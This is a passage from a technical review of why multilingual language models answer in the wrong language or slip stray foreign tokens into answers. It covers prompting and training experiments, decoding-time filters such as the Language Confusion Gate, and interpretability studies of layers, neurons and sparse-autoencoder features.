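Asking models to think about the language first did not consistently help, as it should have if they were only choosing too hastily. *OLA* had each model write down which language it would use, with a short reason, before answering. Most models did worse in the simple setting. In the complex setting, most improved on prompts that called for English and got worse on those that called for Korean, while GPT-5.1 showed the reverse.

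The models mostly erred in choosing the language rather than in following their choice. On average, over 92 percent of answers were in the language the model had just chosen in writing. One model, however, followed its stated choice only 58.7 percent of the time on Korean-grammar prompts.

The team also tried giving the models the rule. A system prompt explained the idea of a matrix language and told them to answer in it, and a longer version added four worked examples. On simple prompts with English grammar, the share of answers in English changed as follows:

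| Model | No rule | Rule | Rule and four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.7% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.4% | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| EXAONE 4 | 52.3% | 45.7% | 48.5% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 57.4% | 34.1% | 38.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75.2% | 26.0% | 2.7% |

Gemini can clearly identify the matrix language, so its poor score without the rule reflects its default choice of language, not an inability to analyse the sentence. The evidence is less clear for the other models. Qwen fell from the best score to the worst, even though the examples showed English questions containing Korean words being answered in English.

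### What post-training changes

Comparing base models with tuned ones gives some indication of where the bias comes from. *OLA* did this for Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 3, using versions tuned on example answers and human or automated preferences. Tuning slightly improved the overall pass rate, but it shifted answers toward Korean and made the models worse when English was the expected language. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, partly reversed this shift. The team attributes the reversal to this training rewarding only correct results, which models may reach more reliably in English.

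Marchisio and colleagues found that tuning on English examples pushed Command R toward English. Post-training can apparently move the preference in either direction, so a multilingual model's bias toward or away from English need not be permanent.

Tuning also increased a different error, mixing a third language into an answer that was otherwise in the right one. In a Korean answer about Liberation Day, for example, OLMo wrote the word for "colonialism" partly in Cyrillic and partly in Hangul, roughly keeping its pronunciation. On prompts with Korean grammar, characters from an unrelated script appeared in 0.24 percent of the base model's answers, 1.88 percent after tuning on example answers, 7.77 percent after preference training and 10.25 percent in the final model. These counts leave out Chinese characters, which Korean writers sometimes use. The third language was most often Russian.

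The user's prompt contained no Russian, so a misread cue is an unlikely cause. The model correctly chose Korean but failed to keep using it for a few characters. Training that targets individual tokens suits this error better than training that compares whole answers. Choo and colleagues trained models on individual tokens and reported that, on average, 99.19 percent of responses passed their language check. They also reported that this damaged general ability less than whole-answer preference training did.

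### Training on mixed prompts

For selection errors, whole answers are a natural unit, since the error usually affects the entire answer. The *OLA* team applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. They call their version code-switching-aware DPO, or CS-DPO. In the reference-free form they used, the loss for a prompt $x$ is

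$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log P(y_w \mid x) - \log P(y_l \mid x)]\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

Ordinary training on text does not include such a comparison. *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) followed two model families through pretraining and found that they became steadily better at predicting language-confused text and never learned to disfavour it. Later training with an explicit penalty reduced the confusion.

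The team made 1,079 pairs of answers to simple Korean–English prompts, each with a preferred answer in the matrix language and a rejected answer that was not. OLMo 3.1 wrote both answers, so the training used answers the model could already produce. If the model never answered a prompt in the matrix language on its own, the team added an instruction naming the language to get the preferred answer, then removed that instruction from the training prompt.

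After one pass through these pairs, the share of English answers to English-grammar prompts with Korean phrases rose from 57.4 to 66.3 percent. Korean-grammar prompts remained above 99 percent. With Chinese phrases, which the training had not included, the share of English answers rose from 32.5 to 49.1 percent. These figures come from the paper's table, but the text gives slightly smaller gains for both language pairs.

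OLMo must have learned more than to answer in English when an English sentence contains Korean nouns, because that lesson would not apply to Chinese. It may have learned to give more weight to the grammar of the sentence, whichever languages are mixed. But a general preference for English in mixed prompts would also explain the gain. The stable Korean results are only weak evidence against this, because the model chose Korean so reliably that a slightly stronger preference for English might not have changed its answers. The pass rate on Chinese-grammar prompts did fall, from 97.4 to 95.9 percent.

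Jang and colleagues trained EXAONE 3.5 and Qwen 3.5 on Korean–English conversations, first with example answers and then with rewards for using the appropriate language. When they tested the models on Korean–Chinese conversations, the share of answers that met their criterion had risen from 55.1 to 73.8 percent for EXAONE and from 48.8 to 72.9 percent for Qwen. A general preference for English could not have produced this improvement. The models had learned something about how a user's background relates to the answer's language that also applied to a new language pair.

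Both experiments suggest that language selection is at least partly shared across languages. If a model had a separate rule for each language pair, training on Korean and English should have left its choices in other pairs largely unchanged. CS-DPO used only a small amount of data, which also suggests that training can adjust the weight of existing cues without teaching the model to write a new language.

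After training, OLMo still answered in the wrong language for about a third of the prompts with English grammar and Korean phrases. The training also did not carry over reliably to the complex setting. The pass rate rose from 77.8 to 84.0 percent with Korean instructions and English text, but fell from 47.9 to 43.8 percent with English instructions and Korean text. Learning to follow the matrix language does not teach a model that a summary should be in the language of the request and a revision in the language of the draft.

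## Examining the token at which the language changes

If language confusion is a local error rather than a wrong setting for the whole answer, a token in the right language should already be a strong candidate at the point where the language changes, and substituting that token should correct much of what follows.

Marchisio and colleagues looked at a small sample of confusion points. They had Command R answer 15 Chinese prompts with 100 tokens each, found English in five of the answers, and located nine confusion points among the 1,500 tokens. At every position they counted the tokens in the nucleus and computed the entropy of the probabilities,

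$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. At the confusion points, the nucleus contained 3.56 tokens on average and the entropy was 1.228. At all other positions the averages were 1.61 and 0.356. Away from their confusion points, the five faulty answers had slightly lower entropy than the ten good ones (0.337 against 0.365), so the model was not unusually uncertain throughout a faulty answer.

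Marchisio and colleagues therefore treated language confusion as a side effect of sampling, but their results with beam search suggest that this is only partly right. Beam search develops several partial answers in parallel and keeps those with the highest overall probability. When the researchers increased the number of partial answers from one to ten, Command R's monolingual word-level pass rate rose from 97.8 to 99.0 percent, but its cross-lingual line-level pass rate fell from 74.1 to 68.4 percent. A wider search apparently avoids stray English words because they make the whole answer less probable. It also apparently finds more answers with entire lines in the wrong language, because these can be more probable than answers in the requested language.

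### Replacing one token

Nie and colleagues tested whether the confusion point affects the rest of the answer. They used Llama 3 8B, which often answers in English whatever the language of the prompt, and a version of it that another developer had instruction-tuned on multilingual data. When Llama 3 left the intended language, they found the confusion point with fastText, replaced that token with the corresponding token from the multilingual version's answer to the same prompt, and let Llama 3 continue.

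On the monolingual prompts of the Language Confusion Benchmark, this raised Llama 3's average line-level pass rate from 36.5 to 68.9 percent. The sibling's own rate was 96.8 percent. The replacement therefore recovered just over half of the gap:

$$\frac{68.9 - 36.5}{96.8 - 36.5} = \frac{32.4}{60.3} \approx 0.54$$

The share of individual lines in the right language rose from 39.9 to 73.3 percent, against 98.0 percent for the sibling, which is a recovery of 57 percent. The averages conceal large differences between languages:

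| Language | Llama 3 | One token replaced | Sibling | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 73.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% | 84% |
| Italian | 34.0% | 86.0% | 100.0% | 79% |
| Chinese | 19.3% | 57.3% | 88.8% | 55% |
| Hindi | 8.0% | 37.0% | 97.0% | 33% |
| Korean | 23.0% | 45.0% | 100.0% | 29% |
| Turkish | 33.0% | 50.0% | 95.8% | 27% |

Turkish, which uses the Latin alphabet, recovered least, while Russian, which uses Cyrillic, recovered about 70 percent, so script does not explain the differences. The source of the prompts also affects the pass rates. For Chinese, the rate rose from 31.6 to 65.7 percent on human-written prompts and from 7 to 49 percent on machine-translated prompts.

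In the experiment, a third of all Llama 3's answers changed from failing to passing. This is good evidence that the language of later output depends on earlier output. If the output language had been fixed as English before generation began and depended only on that setting, one foreign token should hardly have mattered.

The reason the replacement works is less clear. The sibling's token carries content as well as a language, and may start a different sentence from the one Llama 3 would have written. A second attempt at the token might also have helped without the sibling. Drawing a new token from Llama 3's own probabilities would show how much of the gain comes from the second attempt, but Nie and colleagues report no such control. They also do not separate confusion points at the start of an answer from later ones, so the results do not show how much the replacement corrects selection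 and how much it corrects maintenance.

The answers that still failed are just as ambiguous, because Llama 3 may have had a persistent bias toward English that one token could not overcome, or it may have continued correctly for a while and then made a new mistake. Nie and colleagues note that their method does not give an upper bound, so a better choice of token might have fixed more answers. In slides for a talk in September 2025, they called confusion points "critical drivers" of the error and described the repaired model as approaching the sibling's performance. The first description fits the results better, because nearly half the gap remained.

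The experiment also does not show what produced the wrong token. Nie and colleagues trace it to the network's last layers, but its causes could have built up over several earlier tokens.

### How close the right token comes

Zhang and colleagues examined the candidate tokens at confusion points in Qwen3-8B, using their translation test, whose reference translations contain no Latin letters. The wrong-language token ranked first in 56.74 percent of cases, but a right-language token was among the top three in 99.29 percent.

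A conference poster on the same work by Zhang and colleagues casts some doubt on the first figure. The poster's text repeats the figure, but its table lists 43.26 for Qwen3-8B and 56.74 for Llama 3.1 8B, under unexplained column headings. Since these add up to 100, the paper may have confused the share of cases in which the wrong language led with the share in which the right one led. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 141, so the sample was probably small. On either reading, the wrong token led in roughly half the cases.

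Always choosing the most probable token would have prevented Command R's stray "called", but it would guarantee the error in about half of Qwen3-8B's cases. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, the share of translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters fell only from 4.5 to 4.2 percent. A prompt that explained language confusion and gave an example also lowered the share to 4.2 percent.

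The second figure supports the view that the error is local, because the model could almost always have stayed in Hebrew or Thai at that point. It does not show that the model had a correct word available, since a token in the right language is not necessarily a good translation.

### Why some scripts have an advantage

Zhang and colleagues found one reason why the wrong token can win. Each token in the vocabulary has a fixed vector $e_i$, called its output embedding. The model computes the token's score, or logit, by multiplying this vector with the residual stream $h$ as it leaves the last layer:

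$$z_i = h \cdot e_i = \lVert h \rVert \, \lVert e_i \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two vectors. The length of $h$ is the same for every candidate, so the candidates' scores differ only because of how well their embeddings line up with the stream and how long those embeddings are. An embedding's length does not depend on the context, so a longer embedding gives a token a higher score in every sentence where the cosine is positive.

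An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose that $h$ has length 10 and that only two tokens are in contention while the model writes Hebrew:

| Invented token | Embedding length | Cosine | Score | Score divided by embedding length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.6 | 0.50 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Hebrew | 1.1 | 0.70 | 7.7 | 7.0 |

The Chinese token has the higher score, with a probability of 57 percent at a temperature of 1, although the Hebrew token aligns better with the residual stream. When each score is divided by the length of the token's embedding, the Hebrew token leads with 88 percent.

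Another poster by Zhang and colleagues reports a real case of this kind, in which Qwen3-8B wrote a Chinese word for "more" while translating an English sentence into Hebrew. The Chinese token had a probability of 26.17 percent and an embedding length of 1.64, compared with 20.41 percent and 1.07 for the best Hebrew candidate. Dividing each token's score by its embedding length raised the Hebrew candidate to 43.75 percent and removed every Chinese token from the top ten. This restored the Hebrew script, but the Hebrew word for "more", which directly translates the Chinese word, fell from 4.57 to 2.04 percent.

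Long embeddings are unevenly distributed across scripts. Zhang and colleagues took the longest 5 percent of embeddings in each model's vocabulary and calculated the share of each script group's tokens that fell in that set. If length were unrelated to script, every figure below would be about 5 percent.

| Model | Chinese and Japanese | Latin | Other scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.74% | 4.61% | 0.14% |
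| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.38% | 5.95% | 1.34% |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 0.94% | 5.04% | 2.40% |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 0.00% | 7.00% | 0.00% |

Qwen3-8B thus gives many Chinese tokens an advantage over Hebrew or Thai ones. If the columns in the poster's table show how often the wrong language led at a confusion point, dividing by length lowered that share from 43.26 to 14.18 percent in Qwen3-8B and from 56.74 to 26.24 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. Length would then account for more than half of these cases in both models. The calculation covers only confusion points, so it does not show how many correct choices the same adjustment would make wrong.

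Zhang and colleagues state that the bias cannot explain all language confusion. English and Chinese tokens both tend to have long embeddings, so length cannot explain why a model confuses those two languages. Nor can it explain confusion between two languages with little training data, whose embeddings are both short. Length also does not readily explain the confusion in GPT-OSS. None of its Chinese or Japanese tokens have embeddings among its longest, but it still put such characters into 0.38 percent of its answers to programming problems in Arabic and Hebrew.

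### Blocking the wrong script

Because dividing by length is not a reliable correction on its own, Zhang and colleagues used it to train a small filter, the Language Confusion Gate. They first sorted the vocabulary into four families: Chinese and Japanese, Latin, symbols, and all other scripts. They then ran the unmodified model on about 78,000 texts in more than 200 languages. At each position they divided the scores by embedding length, kept the set $S$ of most probable tokens, and labelled each family $F_i$ according to whether it appeared in that set:

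$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \cap F_i \neq \emptyset \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The gate, a two-layer network with under a million parameters, learned to predict these labels from the final residual stream. The labels come from the model's own adjusted predictions, so nobody had to mark which language was correct.

The gate predicts which families are acceptable for the next token. If the current sampling settings would allow a token from another family, the system sets that token's probability to zero. In one Thai example, two Thai tokens had a probability of 18.36 percent each, and two Chinese tokens had 16.21 and 11.13 percent. The gate excluded both Chinese tokens before sampling.

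Three exceptions limit the damage from a mistaken prediction. The gate never blocks symbols or the scripts in the "other" family. It does nothing if no token from the families it predicts is among the model's strongest candidates. It also always permits the family of the most recent non-symbol token, so that it does not cut off an English name or a line of code halfway.

The gate greatly reduced errors in the translation test, except in Gemma, which made few to begin with:

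| Model | Translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters | Translations with stray Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% → 0.1% | 12.1% → 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.0% → 0.0% | 4.4% → 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0% → 0.4% | 8.4% → 2.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2% → 0.1% | 1.0% → 0.5% |

Translation quality, measured by overlap with the reference translations, did not fall in any of the four. The length adjustment also improved the gate. A version trained without it left stray Latin letters in 6.2 percent of Qwen3-8B's translations, three times as many as the adjusted version.

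A filter that blocks foreign characters would reduce their number whether or not the error was local. One of the posters reports that the gate acted on only 0.33 to 0.38 percent of tokens, which is stronger evidence that the error was local. If the model had still favored Chinese after a block, the gate would have had to act on one token after another. Because the gate makes an exception for the previous token's family, it cannot end a run of English once it has begun. Most of its benefit must therefore come from stopping lapses at their first token.

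The gate also blocked some legitimate mixing. In translations where human annotators judged that Qwen3-8B had used English naturally, the gate allowed the English at 86.7 percent of the switches. On sentences whose reference translations contain Latin letters, the share of Qwen3-8B's translations with such letters fell from 46.34 to 25.90 percent. Zhang and colleagues consider this not much below the 38.36 percent in the references, though it is about a third lower. Claude Sonnet 4, without the gate, scored 23.29 percent. The gate adds about 0.4 percent to the computation for each token, and Qwen's production system uses it. Like any check on scripts, it misses an English word in a Spanish answer.

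Ukarapol and colleagues tried a simpler method on Llama 3 8B. They added a constant $\alpha$ to the score of every token in the right script. At a temperature of 1, this multiplies the odds of those tokens against all others by $e^{\alpha}$. The relative probabilities of tokens within the script, such as two Thai tokens, don't change.

With this bonus, fastText classified none of the model's Thai summaries as being in another language, compared with 99.39 percent when the prompt did not name the language and there was no bonus. This comparison probably overstates the bonus's effect, because Ukarapol and colleagues seem to have also named the language in the prompt when they applied it. The error rate for French fell from 40.6 to 0.20 percent, although a bonus for Latin letters helps English as much as French, and naming French in the prompt gave the same 0.20 percent without a bonus. A fairer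 baseline is the error rate when the prompt named the language but there was no bonus. From that baseline, the rate fell from 2.30 percent to zero for Thai and from 27.27 to 10.36 percent for Korean.

They also tested a version that adds the bonus only when the best token in the right script and the best other token have similar probabilities. It did almost as well, with error rates of 0.00 percent for Thai and 11.45 percent for Korean. This fits the idea that many lapses happen when the two probabilities are close, though how close depends on the threshold for "similar".

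### Training at the confusion point

Filters and bonuses leave the model's weights unchanged. Token-Level Policy Optimization (TLPO), a method from Choo and colleagues, changes them, but takes its training signal only from the confusion point. The model answers a prompt, and a program looks for the first token in a wrong language. If there is none, the method skips the answer. Otherwise, it takes the 16 most probable candidates for that position and has the model generate three more tokens after each, since a single character can take several tokens. It then checks whether each result is in an acceptable language and gives the candidate a reward $R(t_i)$.

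Training raises or lowers the probability of each candidate $t_i$ according to its "advantage",

$$A_i = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi(t_i)\,\big(R(t_i) - \mu\big)$$

where $\pi(t_i)$ is the candidate's probability before the update, $\mu$ is the average reward weighted by these probabilities, and $Z$ scales the advantages so that their absolute values add up to 1. With only two possible rewards, the acceptable candidates together receive $+\tfrac{1}{2}$ and the unacceptable ones $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. Each candidate's portion is proportional to its earlier probability, which helps to preserve the model's preferences among acceptable words. A further term penalises departures from the original model.

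Choo and colleagues compared TLPO with methods that train on whole answers, using four small models and four languages and treating English words as neutral:

| Training | Responses that pass | Mean accuracy on ten other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.68% | 58.35% |
| Example answers | 99.14% | 50.71% |
| DPO | 98.31% | 55.94% |
| ORPO, a related preference method | 97.27% | 55.12% |
| TLPO | 99.19% | 58.08% |

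Training on example answers removed about as much language confusion as TLPO, so the pass rates alone are weak evidence of whether the error is local. But training on example answers lowered the models' accuracy by 7.64 points, while TLPO lowered it by 0.27. Part of the larger drop may come from the examples, which the models had not written themselves. DPO is a fairer comparison because it used the models' own answers, and it still lowered accuracy by 2.41 points. Correcting one position therefore seems to be enough for this kind of error, and training on the rest of the answer lowers accuracy unnecessarily.

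These models left the intended language in only about 3 percent of their answers, so the result mostly concerns occasional lapses and does not show that the same training would fix a model that answers most Korean prompts in English. Choo and colleagues also point out that the method needs errors at a clear position in the text, and that it would be difficult to train qualities such as helpfulness this way because they depend on the whole answer.

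When every English word counted as an error, TLPO raised the pass rate from 63.27 to 77.59 percent, but accuracy fell from 58.24 to 56.17 percent. An English technical term is sometimes the most precise word available, so suppressing it can lower accuracy more than suppressing a stray Ukrainian word. Training on example answers lowered the pass rate to 47.20 percent.

TLPO also affected tokens it had not trained on. In a separate experiment, Choo and colleagues used 100 prompts for which exactly three of the eight most probable tokens were in a wrong language, and trained only on those eight. The probabilities of seven other wrong-language tokens also fell. After the full training, the total probability of wrong-language tokens outside the 16 candidates fell, and that of right-language ones rose. Choo and colleagues suspect that the tokens of a language depend on shared components, so that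 suppressing a few of them weakens the rest. Although the error may be confined to one position, the model seems to get the language as a whole wrong there, not just a particular word.

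## Tracing the language through layers, neurons and features

The scores for the next token come from the last layer, but the network may determine the language of that token much earlier. To check, researchers often use the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream of an intermediate layer by the output embeddings. The model itself does this only after the last layer. The result shows which tokens would score highest if the network stopped at that intermediate layer.

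### Shared middle layers and late conversion

Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, reported that Llama 2 often handled non-English prompts by way of English. English words ranked highest in the middle layers, and words in the output language overtook them only near the end. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced which parts of a Claude model contributed to its answers when it had to name the opposite of a word in several languages. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates the feed-forward layers with sparse features. According to the summary in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), some features represented the language of the prompt. Others represented the word's meaning regardless of language (such as "hot") or the scale on which the word and its opposite lie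 (such as temperature).

Direct comparisons of the residual stream support the same conclusion. *LinguaMap* measured how similar the stream was for an exam question and its translation, using English and five other languages. The similarity rose sharply in the early layers, stayed high through the middle and fell in the last layers. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, found the same pattern in three models with 32 layers each, including Llama 3 8B. When they plotted sentences in five languages, each language started in its own region, moved towards the others and separated again at the end. However, Japanese and Korean sentences never fully joined the rest, and Dutch and Italian ones stayed close to English even in the first and last layers.

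If late layers convert a shared representation into a particular language, a model should be able to solve a problem and still answer in the wrong language. *LinguaMap* reports this in Qwen3-32B, which answered 45.17 percent of exam questions in the intended language when the whole prompt was in that language, but only 8.35 percent when the instructions were in English. Its accuracy rose from 51.77 to 60.50 percent with the English instructions.

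The team then trained only the last layers of Qwen3-32B and of Bloom, a smaller multilingual model. This changed 3 to 5 percent of the parameters and raised the share of answers in the intended language from under 20 to over 98 percent, about as much as training the whole model did. The other layers were frozen, so they must already have supplied the information needed to work out the intended language. Before training, the last layers apparently did not use it properly.

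### Is the shared space English?

Researchers disagree about how closely the space that languages share in a model's middle layers is tied to English. Wendler and colleagues, and later Schut and colleagues (2025), describe a space closely tied to English, where the model finds an English answer before translating it. Others describe a neutral space of meanings. Zeng and colleagues (2025), for example, call it a lingua franca without defining it as English.

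*LinguaMap* found evidence for both views. Under the logit lens, the middle layers of Qwen3-32B leaned towards English, but those of Bloom did not lean towards any language. The evidence from Bloom is weak because its middle layers may not have done the reasoning that is supposed to happen in the shared space. In the same study, Bloom solved fewer than 1 percent of the mathematics problems and scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing on the four-option exam questions.

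The logit lens is also a questionable way to settle this dispute, because it expresses every vector in words. A language-neutral representation of a meaning will look English if the closest output embeddings belong to English words. Long embeddings could add to this effect in Llama 3.1 8B, where Zhang and colleagues found that they are most common among Latin-script tokens. In Qwen3-8B, however, they are most common among Chinese and Japanese tokens. If the same is true of Qwen3-32B, embedding length cannot explain why its middle layers look English.

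Tezuka and Inoue also cannot settle whether the shared space is centred on English, because they assume that it is and compute its centre from pairs of English and non-English sentences. The plots suggest that the space is largely shared but lies closer to some languages than to others, probably depending on the training data.

The answer matters for explaining errors. If the middle layers lean towards English, a failed conversion to the target language would leave the output in English, which fits the English articles that Llama 3 wrote for Japanese users. A failed conversion would not explain why a Qwen model inserts Chinese into a Hebrew translation, because that error needs something that actively promotes Chinese.

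### Where failed answers diverge from successful ones

Nie and colleagues looked for the layer at which language confusion becomes visible in Llama 3 8B. They used TunedLens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer, on prompts in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese. For answers with language confusion, they examined the position just before the confusion point. At every layer, they counted how many of the ten most probable tokens were in English and how many were in the intended language, then added up the probabilities of each group. They did the same for answers that stayed in the intended language.

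English tokens dominated the early and middle layers in all four languages. In successful answers, tokens of the intended language then rose steeply and overtook English in the last few layers. In failed answers they lagged, and English stayed dominant or gained. Nie and colleagues conclude that language confusion in this model is primarily a failure to switch to the intended language in the last layers.

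Part of this result follows from how they chose the cases. An answer counts as failed when it contains a token in the wrong language, usually English, so English must rank high at the last layer in those cases. The more informative finding is that English leads in the earlier layers whether or not the answer succeeds. But successful and failed answers could still differ in those layers in ways that the ten leading tokens do not show. A middle layer might represent "answer in Arabic" without ranking any Arabic word near the top, and the last layers might fail because that signal was weak when it reached them. FastText is also unreliable on single tokens, especially when two languages share an alphabet, as English does with Portuguese and Turkish.

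### Scoring neurons and switching them off

To find out what drives the last layers towards English, Nie and colleagues turned to individual neurons. A neuron $k$ in layer $l$ adds its fixed vector $v_k$ to the stream, multiplied by an activation $m_k$ that depends on the context. Its importance for a token $w$ is the amount by which this addition raises the log probability of $w$:

$$\text{Imp}(k) = \log p(w \mid h^{l-1} + A^l + m_k v_k) - \log p(w \mid h^{l-1} + A^l)$$

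Here $h^{l-1}$ is the stream entering the layer, $A^l$ is the contribution of attention, and $w$ is the token at the confusion point. The probabilities come from applying the output embeddings directly to the stream at that layer. If a neuron raised the probability of a stray English word from 10 to 20 percent, its importance would be $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

The 300 most important neurons for each error were concentrated in the last layers. The method is biased towards this result because it measures only each neuron's direct effect on the output. A neuron in layer 10 that causes later neurons to promote English would get a low score, even if the error depended on it. A better test is to switch neurons off and see whether the errors disappear.

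Nie and colleagues set 100 of Llama 3's roughly 459,000 neurons to zero for each language and compared three ways of choosing them. The first chose the neurons that most often ranked among the top 300 by importance, and the second chose those with the highest total importance. The third compared Llama 3 with its multilingual counterpart, which rarely shows language confusion, and chose the neurons whose importance was much lower in the counterpart on the same prompts.

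The most frequent neurons turned out to be irrelevant. Switching them off left the average share of lines in the right language almost unchanged, at 35.75 percent compared with 35.73. Choosing by total importance raised it to 67.08 percent, and the comparison with the sibling raised it to 77.75 percent. Results for individual languages varied widely:

| Language | Llama 3 | Most frequent neurons off | Highest total importance off | Largest drop in sibling off | Sibling |
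|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 28.2% | 27.7% | 50.3% | 89.4% | 100.0% |
| Chinese | 24.0% | 22.1% | 80.6% | 89.4% | 93.8% |
| Hindi | 16.5% | 18.7% | 60.0% | 82.7% | 97.5% |
| Italian | 39.8% | 39.5% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Turkish | 37.6% | 36.5% | 67.6% | 57.3% | 96.9% |
| Korean | 23.5% | 23.1% | 33.3% | 40.3% | 100.0% |

The first method's failure is a useful control because it shows that the choice of neurons matters, and that switching off 100 influential late ones is not enough in itself. Neurons that are important in nearly every error may have a general function, such as producing frequent words, that the sibling also needs.

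By Nie and colleagues' own figures, the edited model came within ten points of the sibling in only four of the 14 languages (Portuguese, Italian, Spanish and Chinese), though they describe it as matching the sibling for most languages. The edit closed the smallest shares of the gap in Korean and Turkish, as did replacing the token at the confusion point. In those two languages, much of the pull towards English must come from outside the 100 neurons, or the model's command of the language may be too weak for it to replace English.

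The edit also worked on prompts from a different source than the ones used to choose the neurons, raising the share of correct lines from 39.9 to 74.25 percent, so it seems to have captured something general about each language. Side effects were small on average. Accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 46.4 to 44.9 percent, and accuracy in judging whether reviews were positive barely changed. On the first test, however, some languages shifted more than the average. Vietnamese fell from 46 to 37 percent and Russian from 37 to 30, while Turkish rose from 46 to 52. None of the tests covered English, where performance is most likely to drop if the 100 neurons promote English words.

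### Hundreds of language neurons and no single switch

A group of 100 neurons can have a large effect even if none matters much alone. Arora and colleagues looked for single neurons that might control the language. They repeated Anthropic's opposites experiment in Llama 3.1 8B, but used the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder. The 54 prompts asked for the opposite of each of six words, such as "big" and "cold", in nine languages.

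The team used an attribution method to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the scores of the leading answers for each prompt. They then checked how well each neuron's contribution separated prompts in one language from the rest. For Hindi, for example, they measured the probability that the neuron's contribution is larger on a randomly chosen Hindi prompt than on a randomly chosen prompt in another language. A value of 0.5 means the neuron is uninformative, and values near 0 or 1 mean it separates the language almost perfectly.

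Hundreds of neurons strongly indicated the language, compared with tens for the word's meaning or its scale. The language neurons were spread throughout the network, with a large peak in the final layers. Neurons for the meaning were in the early and middle layers, and those for the scale were only in the middle. Some language neurons contributed a great deal. One in the last layer had an average attribution of 24.13 percent on Hindi prompts and 0.00 percent on the others. But Arora and colleagues found no neuron that controlled the output language by itself.

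The method can find a single neuron with a large effect when one exists. In another experiment, the same team asked the model for the capital of the state containing a given city, and changing one neuron made it name the state instead in most cases. The failure to find such a neuron for language is therefore some evidence that there isn't one. However, the prompts called for very short answers, so they tested how the model selects a language, not how it maintains one.

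Tezuka and Inoue propose a job for many of these neurons. They suggest that some move the representation from a language's own region into the shared space and others move it back out. To find such "transfer neurons", they computed the centre $C$ of the target region at each layer and scored each neuron by how much closer it brought the stream to that centre, averaged over $n$ sentences:

$$\text{Score}(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\cos(h_i + A_i + m_{k,i}v_k,\, C) - \cos(h_i + A_i,\, C)\Big]$$

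They searched layers 1 to 20 for neurons leading into the shared space (entry neurons) and layers 21 to 32 for neurons leading out of it (exit neurons). Most exit neurons were in the last layer, which agrees with the late conversion that Nie and colleagues observed. Exit neurons also responded more selectively to one language, whereas entry neurons were mostly common to several. That makes sense, since all languages enter the same space but each leaves it for a different region. Related languages shared more exit neurons. The overlap was 0.51 for Dutch and Italian and 0.23 for Japanese and Dutch, on a scale where 1 means identical sets.

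Switching off the 1,000 best exit neurons hindered the return to separate regions. Switching off the 1,000 best entry neurons, about 0.2 percent of the total, made Llama 3 worse at answering questions. On questions it had originally answered fairly well, its average score fell from 0.64 to 0.15 in Italian and from 0.64 to 0.23 in Dutch, while switching off random neurons lowered the score by at most 0.04. Switching off the entry neurons lowered the score by only 0.15 in Japanese and 0.06 in Korean. This fits the theory poorly, because these two languages start furthest from English and should depend most on being moved towards it. Perhaps moving them takes more than 1,000 neurons, or the model answers some questions without completing the move.

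The neuron studies support the view that many scattered components each contribute a little. They don't establish whether, for each language, these components all shift the residual stream in a common direction, which would amount to a shared control channel.

### Finding language features

SAE features offer a cleaner unit than neurons, which tend to mix several functions. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *SASFT*, find language features by comparing averages. For a feature $s$ and a language $L$, they compute the feature's mean activation $\mu_s^L$ on text in that language. They also compute its mean activation in every other language and average those means to get $\gamma_s^L$. The difference

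$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L$$

is large when the feature is much more active in $L$ than elsewhere. They rank all features by this value and treat the top ones as the features of the language. In earlier work, the team had found that removing such features clearly harmed the model's performance in the corresponding language and had little effect on others.

The difference between a feature's average activations depends on how strongly the feature activates as well as how exclusive it is to one language. For example, if one feature has a mean activation of 10 in Chinese and 4 in other languages, and another has 3 in Chinese and 0 elsewhere, the first scores higher (6 against 3), although only the second is exclusive to Chinese.

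Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, measure how often a feature is active in each of 15 languages, ignoring how strongly it activates. They rescale these frequencies to add up to 1 and compute their entropy, which is low if nearly all of the feature's activity falls in one language. They also require that, in that language, the feature be active on more than 10 percent of tokens and in at least 98 percent of the example texts.

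In Llama 3.2 1B, only 540 of about two million features passed. Most were in the middle to late layers, while features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early to middle layers. This result matches the layer studies without relying on the logit lens or a comparison with English. Counting active language features also identified the language of a text about as well as fastText.

Andrylie and colleagues also found that suppressing one language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language but affected other languages relatively little. When the model generated text without a prompt, activating a language's features could shift the output towards that language.

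### The Chinese feature before a switch to Chinese

Deng and colleagues used their features to study stray words like those at a confusion point. In one of their examples, a model writes in English that language models are "AI", then continues with the Chinese word for "systems". The researchers gave five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families about 35,000 prompts in six languages whose answers should contain no Chinese. They then collected the answers that contained Chinese and aligned them at the first Chinese token.

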